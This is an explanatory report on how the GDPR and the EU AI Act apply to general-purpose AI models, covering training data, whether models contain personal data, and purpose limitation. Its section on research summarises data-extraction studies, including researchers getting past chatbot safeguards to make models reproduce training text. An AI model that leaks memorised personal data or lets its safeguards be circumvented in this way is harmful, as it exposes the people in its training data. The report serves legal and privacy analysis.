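# How the GDPR and the EU AI Act jointly govern general-purpose AI models

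## What do the GDPR and the AI Act each require of a company that builds a general-purpose model?

Companies that build general-purpose AI models and offer them in the European Union must comply with two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 and protects people whenever an organisation uses data about them, whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI products themselves and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 and are still considering a proposal to amend the GDPR.

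### Where personal data enter a model

A developer begins by collecting text, images and other material, mostly from the public web and partly from licensed archives or the company's own services. This material includes names, biographies, forum posts and photographs, usually collected without the knowledge of the people they concern. In pre-training, software processes the material and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting what comes next in a text. A model can retain passages of its training data that users can later extract, even though its parameters do not store documents the way a database does. Researchers call this memorisation.

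Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour with a much smaller set of examples. Contractors write some of these, and others come from real conversations, which may contain details about users and people they mention.

The company then releases the model. It either keeps the model on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Once released, the model may produce true or false statements about named people, and the product around it may look those people up on the web. The company also stores users' conversations, which can include details of their illnesses, debts and marriages. If it trains its next model on those conversations, it repeats the process with more intimate data than it collected from the web.

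### The GDPR's working parts

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Information remains personal data after it is published, so a person's name and employer on a public web page are still covered. "Processing" includes nearly every operation on such data, from collection to deletion.

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that decides to scrape the web to train a model is the controller for that scraping and training. It remains the controller if it runs its own chatbot on the model. If a bank builds the model into its customer service, the bank is normally the controller for its customers' data, and the model company is a processor, which handles the data on the bank's instructions. A company with no office in Europe still falls under the GDPR if it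 offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

Under the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect the data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways (purpose limitation), collect no more than those purposes need (data minimisation), keep the data accurate and secure, and delete them once the purposes no longer require them. It must also be able to prove that it does all this. A developer that collects as much of the web as it can, for uses that are not yet known, will find several of these principles hard to follow.

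Every act of processing also needs one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6, which include consent and the performance of a contract. Developers cannot ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so for training they rely mainly on legitimate interest. This basis applies only if the company has a real and lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

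Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing special category data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public, but not legitimate interest. A company whose web crawl collects someone's diagnosis from a relative's blog therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as the legal basis that covers the rest of the crawl.

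The GDPR gives people rights against a controller that uses their data. The controller must tell them about the processing, though Article 14 waives this where the data did not come from them and informing them would take disproportionate effort. They can ask for a copy of their data, for correction and for erasure. They can also object to processing that rests on legitimate interest, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The controller normally has one month to answer a request.

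Before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the processing, its necessity, its risks and the measures against them. Under guidelines that the European data protection authorities agreed in 2017, processing that meets two of nine criteria normally requires an assessment. Large scale and innovative technology are both criteria, so training a general-purpose model will almost always require one. If the risk stays high despite the company's measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

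The member states' independent data protection authorities can demand information, order a company to change or stop its processing, and fine it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment, usually where it has its central administration in the EU, acts as lead authority for its cross-border processing. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If they cannot settle the matter, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, takes a binding decision. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for much of the industry.

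The GDPR's one-stop-shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. A company without one deals with each national authority separately, and each may act alone on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, when Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Even when a company has a lead authority, Article 66 lets another authority adopt urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months.

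### The AI Act's rules for models

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring. The next category, high-risk uses, carries heavy duties and includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme because it has no single use. The Act therefore treats the model as a component, which becomes part of a system when someone adds, for example, a user interface. OpenAI is the provider of both its models and ChatGPT, the system it builds on them, so it has the duties that apply to each.

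A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however it reaches the market. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

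The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numerical threshold, so the Commission set an indicative one in guidelines of July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A firm that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

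Article 51 sets a higher threshold for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the general threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

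Both thresholds measure the amount of computation used in training, regardless of what the training data contains. A hospital supplier could train a small model on a million patient records and stay far below both thresholds, but the GDPR would still apply in full.

Article 53 contains the duties of all providers. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four:

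- The provider must write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the origin of the training data, the computing power and the energy consumption.
- It must give firms that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act.
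- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular must detect and respect the reservations by which rightholders opt out of text and data mining.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content that it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of open-source models, whose parameters and architecture anyone may inspect, use and modify, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for open models.

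Article 53 of the AI Act includes a rule on copyright but none on personal data. A provider's documentation does not have to state its legal basis for processing personal data, and its public summary has to describe the sources of the training content but not the people who appear in it. The most likely explanation is that the legislators thought the GDPR already covered personal data. These duties alone would therefore give people who appear in the training data very little protection.

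Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations under Article 55, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

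These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains them in more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, but only that standard will bring a formal presumption of conformity. A company that has not signed must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

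The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

### One law for rights, one for products

In *EU AI Act*, a comparison of the two laws for privacy professionals, Fazlioglu (2026) describes the AI Act as product safety regulation with a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that enshrines a fundamental right directly. Their legal bases reflect this difference. The GDPR rests on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which lets legislators harmonise the internal market. It follows the same pattern as EU rules for machinery and toys, in which the manufacturer documents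 and tests the product, puts it on the market and answers to a supervisor.

The two laws differ in who can complain. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to an authority, sue the company and claim compensation for damage, and a court can rule without waiting for a regulator. Under the AI Act's chapter on models, the provider owes its duties to the Commission and to downstream firms. Article 89 lets those firms complain about a model provider to the AI Office, but it gives no such right to a person whose data was used in training. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to them, but a person who wants their own data removed from a model has to use the GDPR.

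Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to all personal data that companies process in connection with the Act's rights and duties, and the Act does not affect the GDPR, with two narrow exceptions. One permits the use of special category data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. The other permits some reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by an authority. The 2026 amendments extended the bias exception, which had covered providers of high-risk systems, to providers and deployers of other systems and models.

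Outside those exceptions, compliance with one law does not excuse a breach of the other. A company that scraped personal data without a valid legal basis has infringed the GDPR, even if it keeps flawless technical documentation, publishes its training summary and has signed the Code of Practice. A data protection authority may order it to stop. A company whose training data contained no personal data would still have to meet all of Article 53. Similarly, under Recital 63 of the AI Act, a high-risk system's compliance with the Act does not make its use lawful under other EU law.

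### Fines

Both laws cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| GDPR: principles, legal basis, individual rights, defiance of an authority's order | €20 million or 4% |
| GDPR: impact assessment, security, record-keeping and similar duties | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act: duties of general-purpose model providers (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |
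| AI Act: prohibited practices (Article 99) | €35 million or 7% |

The maximum fine for the model itself is higher under the GDPR than under the AI Act. A company with a turnover of €50 billion can be fined up to €2 billion for unlawful training under the GDPR, and up to €1.5 billion for breaching Article 53 or 55 of the AI Act. The AI Act's 7% maximum applies only if the company also offers or uses a system that the Act prohibits.

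The same conduct can infringe both laws. When national authorities fine a company under Article 99 of the AI Act, they must take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct under other laws. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on model providers, has no such rule and refers only generally to proportionality.

Sanctions other than fines may matter more to a large company. A data protection authority can ban it from processing personal data or order it to delete the data, and the Commission can have a model taken off the market.

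### Timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions of the AI Act apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply to new models |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus and the Data Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
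| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine model providers; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content apply |
| 21 October 2026 | The Council agrees its position on the Data Omnibus |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material applies |
| February 2027 | Parliament expects to agree its position on the Data Omnibus |
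| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

The two omnibus files began as one package. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026) says they were split because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and legislators had to move quickly to postpone them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled their positions in March 2026 and reached a deal on 7 May. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Its second recital, in the European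 Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory structures as the reasons for the change.

The delay helped companies that build models little, because it concerns high-risk systems. The wording of Article 53 and the dates for models did not change. According to the law firm Cobalt, the transparency duties of Article 50, which require that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system, still start on 2 August 2026. The new ban does apply to some of these companies. It covers systems that the provider intends for such images, and image generators that foreseeably and reproducibly create them because the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

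Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended article requires only measures to support it, so the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is slightly too generous in stating that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

The Data Omnibus, COM(2025) 837, has moved more slowly. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wants to narrow the definition of personal data and to let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Parliament's committees on civil liberties and on industry share responsibility for the proposal and published a joint draft report in late June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026),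 the draft largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for individual rights.

The governments agreed their own position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added provisions on sensitive data and legal grounds for AI training. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

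Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only when Parliament has a position too. The Data Omnibus has therefore not changed the GDPR as of December 2026, and companies that train or release a model now must follow the text that has applied since 2018.

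## Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR covers the collection of training data, the training itself and a chatbot's answer about a named person. Regulators disagree about whether it also covers the model, the file of parameters that training produces. If that file contains no personal data, a company can store, copy or sell it without a legal basis, and nobody can demand that the company remove their data from it. If it does, storing the file counts as processing personal data, so every company that keeps a copy would need a legal basis, including one that downloads an open model to its own server. An authority could also order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete both the model and the training data.

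### Hamburg's case that models store no personal data

The best-known argument for the narrow answer is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority (DPA) of Hamburg, Germany. Before text reaches a language model, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and replaces each with a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reflect which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context. According to the Hamburg DPA, the model does not contain the name and only captures that "ller" often comes after "Mü". A chatbot writing about Mia Müller composes a new sentence, whereas a database would look up a record.

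The legal part of the argument is based on the GDPR's definition of personal data, which requires the data to relate to a person. The EU's Court of Justice has found that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers do so, each of which points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The Hamburg DPA argues that tokens and the statistical links between them don't point to anyone, so it considers it irrelevant whether someone has the means to identify a person from the model. Denmark's authority had reached the same result in October 2023 because it considered a model similar to a statistical report.

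Researchers had already made models reproduce training text, but the Hamburg authority argued that a match does not prove storage, because a model can produce a true statement by chance. It added that, under the Court's case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate time, money or labour. According to the authority, an attack on a model needs expertise and a copy of the training data to check the results against, and it may breach German criminal law.

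On this view, people can ask a company for access to, or correction of, what its chatbot writes about them, but they have no rights over the model. Storing a model on a server also raises no data protection question, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

The argument from tokens is too broad, because every digital file consists of numbers that mean nothing individually. A scanned letter is personal data even though no single pixel identifies anyone. The Hamburg authority anticipated a version of this objection and replied that a key can restore the whole text of an encrypted file, but no key restores a model's training data. That is true of the training data as a whole, but it leaves open whether specific passages about specific people can be recovered. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper,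 argues that language models store facts, including facts about people, and that the models themselves therefore have consequences under the GDPR.

### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB for a common position because the national authorities had none. The EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The EDPB reasons that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

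A model designed to provide data about people in its training set can never be anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model that imitates one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training. For all other models, authorities must decide case by case whether the model is anonymous.

The EDPB requires a company that calls its model anonymous to show that two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any person whose data it used in training. The first is that someone extracts that person's personal data directly from the model, with little or no prompting. The second is that someone obtains it from the model's answers, intentionally or not. The data protection authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved and the technology available.

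The same model can therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. A model that only a company's employees can use needs less resistance to attack than one that anyone can download. Output filters make users less likely to obtain personal data through prompts, but they may do nothing to stop someone who has the model's parameters from extracting it.

The burden of proof is on the company. The EDPB lists evidence that an authority might examine, such as how the company chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used differential privacy, a training method that puts a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. The authority should also look at the company's tests against known attacks, although passing them shows resistance only to those attacks. If the authority cannot confirm that the measures worked, it may find that the company has breached its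 duty to prove compliance.

National authorities must take utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, but it does not bind courts. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since taken a position closer to the EDPB's than to Hamburg's. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data.

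### What researchers have got out of models

The EDPB's test and part of Hamburg's argument depend on how easily people can obtain personal data from a model. In the first prominent experiment, in 2021, Carlini and colleagues used only prompts to extract names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. They later found that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage is repeated in the training data, and when the prompt supplies more context. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that in 2023 Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training text from several models and got past ChatGPT's safeguards. They put the cost of an attack at $200. The Hamburg DPA objected that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the work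 of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

Those models are long out of date. Researchers have since studied whether a model that produces a real phone number has memorized it or guessed it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' public training data. Each model was given the 100 tokens that came before an address or number and had to complete the text. The largest model did so correctly for 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt made the answer easy to guess, for instance because it included the person's name or a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded such cases, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

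This supports the Hamburg authority's point that a correct output does not prove that the model has stored the data. It is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models, which have far more capacity to memorise. It also concerns addresses from across the web, many of which probably appeared only a few times.

A simpler experiment on a similarly old model had a different result. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports prompting GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were empty. The outputs contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the model's training data. The header may have steered the model towards that collection, but it contained no part of any address. The researchers needed no special access, which makes it hard to call the effort disproportionate. The Hamburg authority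 would point out that they needed the training data to count the real addresses, but someone who wanted to use an address could send an email to it without that data.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from guesswork more carefully, by comparing how readily a model produces text from its training data with how readily it produces similar text that it cannot have seen. It tests OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of training and 5,000 from after it. Given the start of a passage, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Email addresses and phone numbers are short,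 so experiments on them need this comparison more than experiments on long texts do.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise far more than anyone could extract from it. They compared novels in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same writers. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Extracting the least likely memorised passages would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Since the EDPB counts only means that people are reasonably likely to use, a company could argue that such passages do not matter, but it would still have to account for the 12.3%.

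Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, with no attempt to get around their safeguards. Once the researchers had circumvented the models' safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 only 4.0%. Most runs with other books reproduced 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four. The Gemini and Grok results count against the Hamburg authority's claim that reproduction typically takes a targeted attack, at least for famous texts that appear many times in the training data. The paper also mentions a German copyright ruling against OpenAI, then under appeal, which held that text memorised in a model's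 parameters can be an infringing copy. Copyright law does not decide what the GDPR means, but the court was not persuaded that parameters are too abstract to contain a text.

People can also obtain training text by accident. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often the open model Comma repeated at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training data. It did so in 0.9% of responses to generic prompts, and in 13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training text. At the lower rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would repeat such passages in 9,000 responses a day. Most of these passages would probably contain no personal data, but the EDPB's test also covers unintended disclosure.

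*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) measured what a chatbot can tell a user about a given person, which the experiments above did not. It tested eight models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, on 50 attributes of 100 famous people and 100 people who do not exist. The larger models gave stable facts about the famous people, such as date of birth and native language, with an average precision above 90%, but did badly on net worth and medical conditions.

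The researchers then let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o associated with their names. For 11 of the 50 attributes, the model was right at least 60% of the time. It was right about sex or gender in 94.4% of cases, sexual orientation in 82.9% and eye colour in 74.3%, but it did poorly on dates of birth, height and weight. Much of this accuracy probably comes from inference. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, against 28.4% for the others, and guessing the most common sexual orientation will often be right. However, accuracy was almost twice as high for facts that participants had seen or put online (60.8% against 32.2%), which suggests the model had learned some of them.

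The results for famous people matter most for the law. The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data to be insignificant for any person in the training data, including politicians and actors, even if their data is public. A general-purpose model that reliably gives a minister's date of birth without searching the web therefore seems to fail this test, and no attack is needed to show it. It is difficult to see how any leading chatbot model could pass.

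For private individuals, the evidence is mixed and varies with the model and the kind of data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that broad generalisations about memorisation are impossible even for a single model. This is a good reason for the EDPB to insist on assessing each case. It also makes a company's claim of anonymity expensive to prove, since a test on one kind of data provides little evidence about another.

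### Personal data for whom?

Nine months after the EDPB's opinion, the Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB on whose ability to identify a person matters in deciding whether data is personal. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the list linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, held that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

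The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that a comment expressing an opinion necessarily relates to its author. It also held that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case, so the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no realistic way to identify who wrote them. The SRB still had to inform people, because that duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify them at the time of collection, and the SRB could identify everyone.

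Under the ruling, a model could contain personal data for its developer but not for a customer. The Hamburg DPA's reasoning fits poorly with this, because it treats the holder's means as irrelevant, while the ruling makes them decisive once the information relates to a person. The EDPB's test also needs some adjustment, because it counts the means of the company "or another person". A business that keeps a model on a closed system can now argue more strongly that outsiders' means are irrelevant, since outsiders cannot get a copy.

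The ruling probably helps fewer model users than it first appears to. Deloitte could not identify anyone because someone else held the key. A language model needs no separate key, because a user can type a name and receive facts about that person. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm Vischer, treats the prompt as the means of identification and concludes that the answer depends on how likely people are to use such prompts in a given application. A model that only sorts a factory's maintenance reports might then contain no personal data for the factory, while the same model behind an open chat window would.

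The Commission proposed adding a similar idea to the GDPR in its Data Omnibus of November 2025. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, and it would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The second rule would have helped companies that pass on models or coded datasets, since they would not have had to consider whether their customers could identify people. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the change, arguing that it went well beyond the Court's case law.

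Member state governments have since sided with the regulators on this point. Unless legislators change the GDPR, its existing definition of personal data applies as the Court interpreted it in the SRB case.

### When a company trained the model unlawfully

According to the EDPB's opinion, a data protection authority can fine a company that trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. It can also order the company to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the company could repair the damage by retraining the model. Whether later uses of the model are lawful depends on whether it still contains personal data and on who is using it.

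In the first case, a company unlawfully trains a model that still contains personal data, then puts the model into service itself. If the authority orders the company to delete the data, the company can no longer use them in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to decide whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the use, the unlawful training counts against it when the authority weighs that interest against people's rights.

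The EDPB holds that each controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so a different company that uses the model has to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the company makes no assessment, or ignores a published decision against the developer, its own use may be unlawful too. The Hamburg DPA would hold only the developer responsible. National law can be stricter than either position. Italy's data protection code, for example, prohibits the use of data that someone has processed in breach of data protection rules.

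If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach does not affect it. If the model's operator later collects users' conversations, the GDPR applies to those, but the unlawful training does not make processing them unlawful.

This rule could allow a developer to profit from data it had no right to use. The EDPB limits the risk by refusing to accept an unsupported claim of anonymity, and the authority can still impose measures for the original training. Given the experimental evidence, few developers of large chatbot models could currently use the rule.

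### What a business can check before it uses a model

The EDPB does not say exactly what an appropriate assessment involves, but it mentions the source of the training data, whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It expects a more detailed assessment where the use of the model creates greater risks for the people in the training data. The business should also find out whether the developer has built in filters or access limits that reduce the risk of disclosure.

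A business can look up published decisions itself, but for the source of the training data it has to rely largely on what the developer discloses. The AI Act helps somewhat by requiring the developer, under Article 53 and Annex XII, to tell firms that build the model into their own systems what type of data it used, where the data came from and how it curated them. The public training summary adds the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. A business can use this information to check, for example, whether the developer used a dataset that an authority has already ruled against.

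Besides leaving out the legal basis, these documents do not have to describe tests for the extraction of personal data. They are also unavailable to many of the businesses that need them:

- A firm that merely uses a finished product, such as a chatbot subscription, has no right to the information for system builders and must make do with the public summary.
- A firm that downloads an exempt open-source model gets no more than that, although it holds the parameters itself and so has the most reason to ask what they contain.
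- A business that uses a model from before August 2025 may have to wait until August 2027 for either document.

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data to state in its declaration of conformity that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB notes that authorities may take this declaration into account but that it is not conclusive. The provider has often built its system on someone else's model, in which case it would be vouching for training that it did not carry out and cannot inspect.

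A business that wants better evidence must therefore ask for it in the contract. It could request the developer's impact assessment and extraction test results, and a promise to report any finding of infringement. A large bank may obtain these, but a small firm has little bargaining power. Both can at least test the model by asking it about people whose data it might contain.

They should repeat the test after fine-tuning, because a model that reveals little at first may reveal more later. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that had learned email addresses and then lost much of their ability to reproduce them during further training. Fine-tuning the models on their own guesses, without any real addresses, raised the share of recoverable addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

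## May personal data be used to train a model whose uses are not yet known?

A developer needs a specified purpose and a legal basis before it starts collecting personal data for training, whether or not the finished model contains any. The purpose is hard to specify because companies sell general-purpose models on the promise that customers will find their own uses for them. Most European regulators who have dealt with the question accept such training under conditions. They let the developer describe what the model can do instead of what people will do with it, and they accept legitimate interest as the legal basis if the developer takes enough precautions.

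### Is "training a general-purpose model" a specified purpose?

Purpose limitation requires a company to decide why it wants personal data before collecting it. This lets people know what to expect and lets an authority judge whether the company collected more than it needed. "Improving our services" fails as a purpose because it does not rule out any use of the data. "Training a general-purpose model" fails for the same reason unless the developer adds detail.

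According to 2024 guidance from the CNIL, France's data protection authority, a developer that cannot yet name a model's uses must name the type of model and its technically feasible functions and capabilities. The CNIL considers "developing a generative AI model" too vague, but accepts developing a large language model that can answer questions, summarise and translate text, and write code. It also encourages developers to name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions they have excluded by design.

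In its December 2024 opinion, the EDPB similarly asked developers for the type of model, its expected functions and whatever they already know about the context of use. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) contain one short paragraph on purpose limitation, which refers back to that opinion.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office applies a nearly identical version of the GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. It treats developing a model and developing each application built on it as separate purposes, so a developer need not foresee every application. It also warned in 2024 that a developer that states its purpose as broadly as "developing a generative AI model" would struggle to explain which processing that covers. A developer that doesn't know how others will use its model will also find it hard to show that those uses respect people's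 rights.

A list of capabilities is a weak limit. "Summarising text" covers both a student's lecture notes and an insurer's file on a claimant, and the lists for competing chatbot models would be similar. Regulators respond that the list covers only development, so the insurer needs its own purpose and legal basis when it uses the model. That is a reasonable reading of the GDPR, but the protection it offers depends on someone checking the insurer. It also does not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on how the GDPR is interpreted.

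### Data from someone else's website

Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets a compatibility test for organisations that want to reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent. They must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect people, and which safeguards apply.

The compatibility test mainly concerns data that an organisation already holds. A developer that scrapes a forum is collecting the posts for the first time and for its own purpose, so it has no earlier purpose of its own to be compatible with, though it still needs a legal basis. A forum operator that sells its archive to a developer has to ask whether the sale is compatible with running the forum. Purpose limitation is therefore a bigger obstacle to a negotiated sale than to scraping without permission, which is an odd result.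 Users' original reasons for posting still matter when the developer has to consider what people could reasonably expect.

Many developers use datasets that someone else scraped. The EDPB considers the scraper and the developer each responsible for their own processing. But a scraper that works on the developer's documented instructions is only a processor, and two organisations that choose the collection criteria together share responsibility. The CNIL expects a developer that downloads a ready-made dataset to check that it is not manifestly unlawful, as a dataset from a data breach would be.

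### One post, from forum to chat log

Suppose that in 2019 a woman called Anna asks on a public cycling forum, under her own name, how soon she can race again after heart surgery. Her post could pass through these steps:

| Step | Purpose | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator publishes the post | Running a forum | Contract with Anna |
| A developer scrapes the forum | Building a dataset for a language model with stated capabilities | Legitimate interest |
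| The developer pre-trains the model | Developing that model | Legitimate interest |
| A health company fine-tunes the model on posts by heart patients | Building an assistant for patients | Consent, or possibly legitimate interest |
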